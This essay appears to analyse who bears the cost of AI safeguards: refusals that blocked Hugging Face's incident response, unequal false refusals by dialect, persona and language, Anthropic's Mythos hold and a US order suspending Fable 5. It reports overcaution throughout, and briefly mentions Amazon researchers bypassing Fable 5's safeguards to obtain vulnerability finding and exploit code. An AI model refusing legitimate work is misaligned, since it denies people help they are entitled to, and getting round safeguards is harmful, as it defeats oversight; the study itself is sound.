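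One advantage of switching to GLM-5.2 was that the log, which contained some of the stolen credentials, never left Hugging Face's systems. The company now advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident. Lee gives the same advice, and thinks a process for requesting exceptions is no substitute. He also helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed.

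Hugging Face was unusually well placed to follow its own advice because hosting open-weight models is its business. A commenter on the disclosure asked what smaller organisations without expensive hardware were supposed to do. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers could run GLM-5.2 well enough. A school district or a rural hospital might afford the computers, but it would also need someone to set them up and use them during an attack.

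### Whether defenders lose overall

Hugging Face pointed out that no usage policy had restrained the attacker, while safeguards had blocked its own investigation. Randolph Barr, the security chief of Cequence Security, made the same complaint in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. The complaint was more accurate than either knew, because OpenAI had deliberately run its models without the usual classifiers to measure what they could do. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, soon cited the incident to argue against limits on American models. Hugging Face itself, however, had written, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

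That position is consistent, because defenders stand to gain more from these safeguards than most people do. A company with a security team is a likely target of the attacks the safeguards are supposed to make harder.

Suppose, with invented figures, that safeguards on hosted models lower a firm's yearly chance of a serious break-in from 5% to 4%, and that a break-in costs $2 million. The safeguards save the firm an average of $20,000 a year. If refusals add $100,000 to the cost of each remaining break-in, they cost the firm an average of $4,000 a year, leaving it $16,000 ahead. But in a year when a break-in happens, the firm will notice only the refusals. If the safeguards lowered the chance only to 4.9%, they would save $2,000 a year while refusals cost $4,900, and the firm would be better off without the safeguards.

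As with biology, the answer depends largely on what attackers can do without the hosted models. A good open-weight model, GLM-5.2, reduced Hugging Face's loss, but attackers can download it too, and the better it is at hacking, the less protection anyone gets from safeguards on Claude. Still, reading a log is probably easier than finding an unknown flaw in someone else's software, so a model could be good enough for Hugging Face's investigation and still be much less useful to an attacker than the best hosted models would be. In that case, the safeguards would still give some protection to the firms they occasionally block.

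### A claim anyone can type

Hugging Face said that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The providers largely agree that they can't do so from the text alone. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* acknowledged in July that many security professionals do legitimate work that overlaps with what the safeguards block. Anthropic has them apply for looser safeguards, and says it must be able to confirm who an organisation is and what it does.

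A statement in the request that the work is authorised can't serve the same purpose, because anyone can type it. About 6% of the students' requests included one. Suppose that one in 1,000 requests for help with malicious code comes from an attacker, and that 30% of attackers' requests include such a statement, because attackers have more reason to reassure the model. At the students' rate, about 60 of the 999 honest requests would include one, compared with an average of 0.3 for the single attacker's request. A request with the statement would then have about a one in 200 chance of coming from an attacker, five times the chance for requests overall.

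A model may therefore be right to treat a claim to be on the blue team as weak evidence that the user is an attacker. But refusing everyone who makes that claim would still turn away about 200 defenders for each attacker. If models trusted the claim instead, attackers would all start making it. Checked identity is better evidence because it is harder to fake, although a criminal could steal a verified user's account, and an employee could misuse their access.

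Checking takes time, however, and defenders don't know in advance when they will need approval. A two-day wait sets a biologist's work back two days, but it may give an intruder two more days inside a security team's systems.

### The verification programmes in July

Both companies already had programmes for defenders when the attack began. OpenAI had started Trusted Access for Cyber in February, with basic safeguards for everyone and wider access for defenders (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In May, security teams could use GPT-5.5 through the programme, and OpenAI began a limited preview of a version made for security work (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, was free.

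Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, nevertheless said after the attack that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards, SecureWorld reported. She overstated the problem, since a responder could have applied to either programme, but her claim was close to true for a team already under attack.

Hugging Face was not in OpenAI's programme at the time. Anthropic aimed to answer applications to its own programme within two business days, so a team that applied on Monday 13 July could expect a decision by Wednesday, one day before Hugging Face published its account. Only an administrator could apply. Anthropic's programme covered Opus and Sonnet but not Fable, and it was closed to customers who used Claude through the widely used cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. Members also had to let Anthropic keep their data, which for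 Hugging Face would have included copies of its stolen credentials.

Customers whose agreements bar Anthropic from retaining their data also faced conflicting instructions. The application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, says that they are not eligible and should ask their sales representative. The July help page said that they could set up a separate workspace with data retention switched on. Someone trying to stop an attack would lose time finding out which was correct.

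Approval might not have solved the problem. In July, Anthropic sorted the requests it blocked into prohibited uses, such as stealing data in bulk or writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Verification lifted only the dual-use blocks. Reading the record of an attack belongs in neither group, so the blocks at Hugging Face look like false positives even by Anthropic's rules, unless the company kept a safety margin here as it did for biology. If the classifier labeled a log of stolen data as an attempt to steal data, it would presumably have done the same for a verified customer.

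### What changed afterwards

After the attack, OpenAI added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, helped the company use OpenAI's models to improve its defences, and urged other defenders to apply. This looks more like compensation for the break-in than for the refusals, since the models known to have refused were Anthropic's. OpenAI has since been reaching defenders through organisations that already serve them. In August, it announced in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that it was extending its cyber models to security firms. It later described a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares information about threats with American public bodies such as schools, hospitals and water utilities. The pilot may help a small utility more than an application form would, because the utility wouldn't need anyone on staff who can direct a model through an investigation.

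Anthropic made larger changes to its own programme. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it promised to loosen the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet further for verified users and to add Mythos-class models, which had until then gone mainly to selected partners in Project Glasswing. The new version opened in October, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out its terms.

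| | July 2026 | Since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Opus, Sonnet | Newer Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models |
| Levels of access | One | Three |
| Incident response | Not mentioned | Listed under the lowest level |
| Target for a decision | Two business days | Two days for the lowest level |
| Google's cloud | Not available | Available |
| Amazon Bedrock | Not available | Restricted |

The lowest level, Defense Access, covers most of what Hugging Face needed, including malware analysis. Both organisations and individuals can apply for it. The other two levels are for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. Anthropic says applications for the middle level are taking longer than its two-week target because of high demand.

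Two days is still too long for a team that first applies during an attack, so the new terms mainly help those who apply beforehand. Applicants for Defense Access need multi-factor login and must replace the keys their software uses to reach Claude at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login and stop accepting long-lived keys. As with the biology programmes, a large institution will find these rules easier to meet than a volunteer who maintains free software, although Anthropic invites both to apply. Approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work.

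The companies also decide whom to turn down. An earlier October version of the programme's page listed some of Anthropic's reasons, including an applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) had already described selective access as a new source of power in the industry. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on which models they can use.

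Many organisations have no security team and call in an outside firm when something goes wrong. Hugging Face also brought in forensic specialists. A firm's own membership in Anthropic's programme does not cover work for its clients. The firm has to join first and then apply again for each service it sells, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. A hospital that discovers a break-in on a Saturday therefore depends on whether the firm it calls has already completed this process, which the hospital has probably never thought to ask.

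## Groups of users whose harmless requests are refused more often

Biologists and security teams trigger safeguards because they work on things that can be dangerous. AI models may also refuse some people more often because of the language they write in or something they have said about themselves, even though their questions are no riskier than anyone else's.

Researchers have studied two separate effects. With unequal false refusals, a model refuses harmless requests from some groups more often than from others, which hurts the users in those groups. With selective refusal, a model declines to write an insulting joke about one group but writes the same joke about another, which hurts the people the joke is about, who may never have used the model.

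### One threshold, two false positive rates

A filter can learn to treat a dialect or a word as a sign of danger. This can happen when labellers who don't know the dialect mistake its slang for abuse, or when a word like "Muslim" appears mostly in hateful training examples. The filter then rates harmless messages containing that dialect or word as more dangerous than they are. Chat models can learn the same association when developers train them to decline requests.

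The table gives invented scores for 10,000 harmless messages from each of two groups. Group B's messages often contain words that the training labels linked with toxicity.

| Danger score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 800 | 1,400 |
| Above 0.8 | 200 | 600 |

A filter that blocks every message scored above 0.8 has a false positive rate of 2% for group A and 6% for group B. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.5, the rates rise to 10% and 20%. A higher threshold for group B would close the gap, but the developer would have to know which group each message came from, and more of the harmful messages from group B would get through. An overall average can hide the gap, as it did for the biologists. If group B sent a tenth of all harmless messages, the average false positive rate at the 0.8 threshold would be 2.4%.

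Between 2019 and 2021, researchers found that hate-speech filters disproportionately flagged African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reviews some of this work and what followed. The filters flagged the dialect even when a post said nothing about race, and later research traced some of the errors to grammar and word choice. Automated filters also remove a disproportionate amount of the dialect from the text that developers use to train language models. In some datasets, it makes up as little as 0.007% of documents.

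In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) sent non-toxic prompts to Meta's chat model Llama 2 and found that its safety training reduced its helpfulness more for some demographic groups than for others. They give the hypothetical example of a financial chatbot that won't deal with a client named Mohammed.

### Users who state an identity

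The largest recent test suggests that the problem is shrinking. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open-weight models on about 127,000 prompts each. Every prompt combined one of 15 personas, such as a Muslim person or a transgender woman, with a simple task. On average, the models refused 1.4% of prompts when judging whether one sentence followed from another, 5.6% when rating a text's politeness, and 14.7% when rating its offensiveness. On the offensiveness task, newer models in two of the three families refused far less.

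| Family | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 87.4% (Llama 2 13B) | 0.1% (Llama 3.2 3B) |
| Qwen | 17.3% (Qwen1.5 32B) | 0% (Qwen2.5 32B) |
| Gemma | 0.2% (Gemma 7B) | 13.2% (Gemma 2 9B) |

In one statistical analysis, the choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt. The researchers conclude that earlier work had overestimated the effect of personas.

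Some of the shrinkage in the gaps between groups is arithmetic, since a model that refuses one prompt in 1,000 can't refuse any two groups at very different rates. Where models still refused, the persona named in the prompt could change the refusal rate a lot. Gemma 2 9B refused almost no prompts on the offensiveness task when no persona was named.

It is less clear that the extra refusals show a bias against minorities. Across the politeness and offensiveness tasks, models refused most often for a Black persona (14.7%), but the second-highest rate was for a white persona (12.3%), far above the rate for a man (4.3%). Any mention of race may have been enough to make refusals more likely. The prompts also seem to have asked the model to play the persona, because Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues list an inability to adopt it as one reason for refusals. A model that won't pretend to be a Black person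 might still answer a Black user normally.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies of the user before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a foreigner with little education and poor English, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. One refusal included the explanation that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

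GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B refused these users no more often than they refused users with no biography. But all three models answered the questions about misconceptions less accurately for less educated users, a harm that refusal rates don't measure. The researchers acknowledge that their AI-generated biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. The models are also old now, although the paper appeared at a major conference only in January 2026.

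Haq and Saldías compared the effects of stating a user's identity and implying it through dialect. They gave Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B 2,219 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the prompt described the user as a Black man than when it described him as a white man, while Qwen refused nobody. When the instructions were in African American English and stated no identity, the racial gap almost disappeared, and Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect gets around the safeguards.

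A simpler explanation, based on the paper's own counts, is that the user's biography made most of the difference and the dialect made little. Nearly all of Gemma's refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. It evaded 630 prompts when the biography said the user was Black, compared with 116 in African American English and 95 in standard English with no stated identity. Some of these evasions may not come from safety training, because a model that asks for the rest of an unfinished sentence may just be confused.

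*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) also reports a small gap between dialects. Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of prompts in African American English and 39% of those in standard American English. Further training to make the model fairer cut both rates, to 5.5% and 2.9%, but the rate for African American English was then almost twice the rate for standard American English.

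None of these experiments observed real users, who rarely mention their race or education before asking a question. This limitation matters less than it used to, because some chatbots now remember details from earlier conversations. MIT News' *Study*, an account of the work on less educated users, raises this concern about ChatGPT's memory feature. Someone who once mentioned leaving school at 14 might get worse answers for months.

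### Users who write in other languages

A model can identify the language of a request without any background information about the user. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave four open-weight models 200 harmless and 199 harmful requests in English and five Indian languages. On average, the models refused 1.6% of the harmless requests in English and 6.9% in the Indian languages. The results for Tamil show that its speakers can be worse off in two ways.

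| Model | Harmless, English | Harmless, Tamil | Harmful, English | Harmful, Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0% | 4.0% | 71.9% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.5% | 5.0% | 80.9% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.5% | 9.0% | 75.9% | 59.8% |
| Sarvam-M | 1.5% | 4.5% | 82.4% | 80.4% |

All four models refused more harmless requests in Tamil than in English, and three of them also refused fewer harmful ones. Those three were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Tamil, whereas a stricter threshold would have raised both refusal rates. In Kannada, Gemma refused 14.5% of harmless requests and 93% of harmful ones, both well above its rates in English, which looks more like the effect of a stricter threshold.

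Claude Fable 5 may also block safe prompts more often in African languages than in English. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tried to use it to grade other models' answers to prompts in English and ten African languages. Fable 5 blocked 12 of 350 safe prompts in English (3.4%) and 40 of 370 in the African languages (10.8%). The researchers stopped the test early to save money because it blocked so many prompts overall, most of them unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash blocked none of the safe prompts in any language. The sample is small, and the text Fable 5 was grading included the other models' answers, which may have set off some of the blocks.

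In *TukaBench* (2026), models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts, with no clear difference between English and African languages, but the African-language prompts produced more incoherent or irrelevant answers. These results may conflict with the Indian ones partly because the researchers counted differently. Garg and colleagues recorded any answer that gave no substantive help as a refusal, while *TukaBench* had a separate category for off-target answers. A Telugu speaker who checked 320 of the labels in the Indian study disagreed with 68, all of them cases where the software had recorded a refusal and the reviewer saw an answer. Separating refusals from poor answers matters for choosing a remedy, because loosening safeguards won't help a model that handles Telugu poorly.

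The other exception is *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), in which English speakers did worse. GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Most of the refused prompts concerned race or ethnicity, and the model refused 17.8% of the prompts that mentioned a "Black person". Gemini refused nothing in either language. Developers do most of their safety training in English, so an English identity word may trigger a refusal when its Swahili equivalent doesn't. English may therefore seem to do worse when the prompts name social groups, and other languages when the prompts are everyday requests.

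### Which groups the safeguards protect

Selective refusal concerns requests that a model should refuse no matter who asks. Khorramrouz and Levy (2026), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, made templates from 800 such requests, including one for a blog post arguing that a group doesn't deserve good healthcare. They filled in the templates with 41 groups and sent the resulting prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all released in 2024.

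| | Most protected | Least protected |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French people |
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Other men and women |
| Religion | Jews, Muslims | Taoists |
| Sexual orientation | Varied by model | Heterosexual people |

The pattern was fairly consistent, although GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender. Khorramrouz and Levy did not measure how vicious the resulting texts were, so the table shows how often a model complied but not how much harm it did.

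Whether safeguards leave Taoists worse off depends on the baseline. If a model with no safeguards would have written hostile posts about any group, the safeguards have still helped Taoists, though less than they have helped Jews. Taoists would be worse off than with no safeguards only if people who wanted to stir up hatred switched to targets the model allowed.

A model's sensitivity to hate against a group can also lead it to refuse harmless requests from that group's members. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts in neutral language, as a moderator might. Depending on the model and the dataset, between about 3% and 32% of the answers were refusals or contained unwanted moralising. The share of posts attacking a nationality was 1.63 times as high among these failures as among all the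 posts. The ratio was 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender. The models refused more often when posts were more toxic, and these ratios don't adjust for that, so the target group may explain only part of the difference. Translating the English posts into Chinese, rewriting them in Chinese and translating them back cut the failure rate from 11.8% to 1.1%, which suggests that the English wording caused many of the failures.

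Models were more likely to refuse hostile requests about Muslim and transgender people, but also more likely to refuse harmless tasks when a prompt gave the model a Muslim or transgender persona. To some extent, then, the groups disadvantaged by refusals also benefit from them. But a Muslim student who can't get help with an essay on her religion may not be the person a hateful post would have reached.

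### Losses that people can't see

A biologist blocked by Fable 5 can usually tell that her subject is the reason, and she can complain or apply for access. A Tamil speaker whose request is refused can't tell that the model would have answered the same request in English unless she tries it. Since she doesn't know that she has lost anything, it isn't useful to ask her what compensation she would accept.

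Good statistics would show which group is refused more often, but not which refusals are due to the higher rate. In the invented example, the filter blocked 600 harmless messages from group B. It would have blocked 200 at group A's rate, so 400 were extra, but nobody can say which ones. A company could divide a payment among everyone in group B, but if B were a racial group, the company would first have to record its users' race, which many of them would not want.

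Paying for every false refusal, whoever received it, would avoid that problem. Group B would automatically get three times as much as group A. But someone would have to identify the false refusals, and users who assume that everyone gets the same answer have little reason to report theirs. Trusted access lets a virologist prove that she has a good reason to ask about viruses, but it doesn't help someone asking for a recipe in Tamil, because that request needs no special reason.

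Differences in refusal rates between languages are the easiest place to start, because a company can measure them without learning anything about its users. It could send its model the same few hundred harmless requests in every language it supports, much as Garg and colleagues did, and publish the refusal rates.

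## Firms and foreign users kept from Claude Mythos and Fable

In 2026, two decisions denied whole groups of people access to Anthropic's strongest models altogether. First, Anthropic held back its Mythos class for about four months while selected organisations used it to look for security flaws. Then, three days after the general release, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using the new models, and Anthropic switched them off for Americans too.

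### Inside and outside Project Glasswing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company first had Mythos-class models in February. He says the general release waited until June for stronger cybersecurity safeguards, Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*. A data leak, reported by Fortune (2026), accidentally revealed the models to the public in March. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes a leaked draft in which Anthropic warned of coming models that would "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

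On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make it generally available. It gave the model to the members of Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable model. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access too.

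Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes some of the flaws the model had found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

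In the same post, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The project had about 200 members, or roughly one in 1,000 of that number.

Many of those left out still gained. A hospital that runs Windows or Linux gets the repairs when it updates, and it was safer while attackers couldn't use the model either. The clearest losers were firms with their own code and the staff to repair it, because they could have used the model as the partners did. Security companies competing with CrowdStrike also had a commercial complaint, because CrowdStrike had a tool they couldn't buy. A law firm that wanted a better model for ordinary work had to wait until June.

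Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project, or about $2 million each if divided evenly among the first 50 or so organisations. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens, two and a half times Fable 5's later price. Unlike the levy in the biology example, which compensated the people who lost out, these credits went to organisations that already had the advantage, including some of the world's richest companies.

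There is a reasonable case for giving partners credits, because they encourage partners to check more of their code, which benefits everyone who uses it. But Apple and Google had good reasons to do the work anyway and could have paid for it themselves, so the credits probably made more difference at the smaller organisations. Anthropic also donated $4 million to groups that support the security of open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. That donation, equal to 4% of the credits, was the closest thing to compensation for people outside the project.

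### How much a head start is worth

A firm needs a head start mainly because repairs are slow. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. The partners' 10,000 flaws average about 200 per partner. Suppose a firm has 200 flaws and can repair 40 a month. The table shows its exposure in flaw-months, where one flaw-month is one flaw left open for one month after attackers get an equally good model.

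| Head start | Flaws still open when attackers catch up | Exposure in flaw-months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 600 |
| 1 month | 160 | 400 |
| 2 months | 120 | 240 |
| 3 months | 80 | 120 |
| 4 months | 40 | 40 |
| 5 months | 0 | 0 |

If the firm repairs *r* flaws a month and still has *m* months of work left when attackers catch up, its exposure is

*r* × *m*(*m* + 1) / 2

The first month of head start removes 200 flaw-months and the fifth removes 40, so on these figures Anthropic would have reduced total exposure by taking the fifth month from one firm and giving a first month to another. That is an argument for admitting more organisations sooner. But the figures weight all flaws equally, and a flaw in Linux does more damage than one in a single company's payroll software. Each new member also increases the chance that someone steals or misuses the access.

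Other developers seem to have caught up quickly. In June, Anthropic expected many AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. By October, Constantin notes, Anthropic was saying that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. The first partners therefore had a head start of about six months, and those invited in June about four.

Firms outside the project got Fable 5 in June, but its safeguards blocked requests to find vulnerabilities, and Anthropic did not open Mythos-class models more widely to verified security teams until 6 October. In the meantime, these firms could have found some of the easier flaws with Claude Security, a product that scanned code using weaker models such as Opus 4.8.

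### The lead Anthropic says it gave up

Anthropic says the hold on Mythos hurt it too. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote in October. He was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company over a leaked draft of an AI safety bill. Amodei listed the hold as one of nine sacrifices in the company's defence.

The claim is plausible but hard to check, because outsiders can't see which unreleased models Anthropic's competitors had in February. Anthropic did keep some of its lead. When Fable 5 came out in June, it had the highest score of any model on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*. It scored 53.3%, compared with 45.7% for Opus 4.8. The hold delayed sales, but Anthropic's own researchers could presumably keep working with the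 model. Saying publicly that the model was too powerful to sell may also have helped advertise it.

Anthropic had some control over how long the hold lasted. It doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards, but only in the month before the launch. Adding the extra staff in February might have shortened everyone's wait, although the company also wanted to try the new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first.

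### The order of 12 June

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of Friday 12 June, describes a letter the company had received from the US government at 5:21 pm that day. The government used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

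The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic replied that this was nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. The company objected to recalling a widely used product over one narrow bypass and said the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

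The government's position was easier to defend than Anthropic suggested. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous to release. If people could easily get around the safeguards, Fable 5 would pose much the same danger. The security researcher Peter Girnus said Anthropic's own warnings had supplied the "legal predicate" and accused the company of treating them as branding.

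It matters whether the bypass gave people the dangerous abilities or only some harmless ones that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution. Anthropic says it was the latter, and that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Both claims come from a company that needed the order lifted. A public assessment from CAISI would have been better evidence, but officials had reportedly told the centre earlier that month to stop publishing its evaluations.

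Even if the danger was real, nationality was a poor way to identify who posed it. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, and the order covered millions of foreigners with no interest in hacking. The Commerce Department may have restricted access by nationality because export controls were the power it had.

The motive for the order also drew suspicion. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after a dispute over military use. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery".

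### Customers, foreign staff and refunds

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model and warns that software built on Fable 5 might stop working. Some companies' tools adopt the latest model automatically, so a firm could have been relying on Fable 5 without anyone there choosing it.

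The firm also told clients to identify which employees were foreign nationals, because letting a foreign colleague in the same building use a controlled model can count as an export. The harm to foreign staff could last much longer than the order, since an employer who fears another order has a reason to keep them off projects that depend on the newest models. At Anthropic, the order covered people who may have helped build Fable 5. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies to go home.

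American organisations also got access back first. On 26 June the government let a group of them use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign Glasswing partners. Those partners presumably still had Mythos Preview, which the order didn't mention, so their defensive work could have continued.

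Anthropic apologised to its customers, but neither of its statements about the order mentions refunds, and there is little evidence that it paid any. Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026), relying on users' accounts and press coverage, reported that people who had upgraded their subscriptions between 9 and 14 June could get a partial refund if they cancelled by 20 June. If this was right, customers could get money back only by giving up their whole subscription, including access to the older models that still worked.

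According to The Free Press Journal, the order also cut short an introductory period in which subscribers' plans included Fable 5. When the model came back, subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on it, and only until 7 July. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* noted that this was less time than Anthropic had originally offered. After complaints, Anthropic extended the offer to 19 July, which may have made up for the lost time, but it kept the half-allowance cap.

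When the offer ended, Anthropic gave subscribers on the cheaper Pro and Team Standard plans a one-time $100 credit, as The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reported. The credit was not compensation for the suspension. Subscribers on the more expensive Max plan had lost the same 19 days in June, but they got no credit because their plan still included Fable 5.

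### The price of restoration

To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security work.

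Fable 5 already had a larger safety margin for cybersecurity than any earlier Claude model, and the new classifier widened it. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the classifier denied programmers harmless help while making the public almost no safer. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just said could find the same flaws. An attacker could therefore get much the same answer from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards stopped it.

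Whether the classifier left programmers worse off also depends on the baseline. With it, Fable 5 was worse for them than it had been on 11 June, but on 29 June they had no access to the model. Anthropic can fairly say that the classifier restored their access, though by its own account the order should never have removed it.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. This should make a sudden suspension less likely. But if testing delays a release, customers will get the next model later, without knowing how long the delay was.

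### Who decided, and on what evidence

| | Four-month hold | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Anthropic | The US government, though Anthropic extended it to Americans |
| Notice | None, but outsiders had no access to lose | None, and customers lost access the same evening |
| Chance to object | No appeal described | Talks for Anthropic, public letters for others |
| Evidence shown | Details of some repaired flaws | A letter without details, and verbal evidence |

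Anthropic gave much better evidence for its own decision than the government gave for the order. It published technical details of some of the flaws the model had found, after the software's owners had fixed them. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets it prove later what it had found. Security experts could therefore check that at least some of the danger was real, but not whether the hold needed to last four months or whether Anthropic had picked the right partners.

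The government acted much faster, and may have believed it had to because Fable 5 was already on sale. A company can take months to choose partners for an unreleased model. Urgency might explain why the letter arrived without warning on a Friday evening, but not why Anthropic, by its own account, had to work out which report the government was worried about.

Anthropic could negotiate, but its customers had to rely on others to speak for them. Foreign users had even less influence because they couldn't vote in American elections. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported that researchers signed open letters asking for the models to return, and that members of Congress from both parties wrote on 18 June to ask for the legal justification. When the controls ended, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said in a post that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in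 Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

Anthropic complained that the government had not followed a transparent and fair process set out in law. A firm left out of Project Glasswing could have made a similar complaint about Anthropic, which announced its partners without describing any way to appeal. A private company has more freedom to choose its customers than a government has to ban a product, but as these models become more important to security, exclusion by the company can harm a firm as much as exclusion by the government.

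### The November pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had again stopped the general release of new frontier models, this time until it improves the classifiers that block misuse. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring. The six-week delay in many headlines was a separate decision to postpone training the next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

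The pause takes nothing away from existing Claude users. Amodei said it had delayed some launches but gave no end date, so customers cannot tell how long they will wait.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Investors did not seem worried. The company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% when the market opened that day, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have thought that the delays would cost little, or that a serious accident would cost more, but one morning's trading isn't enough to tell which.

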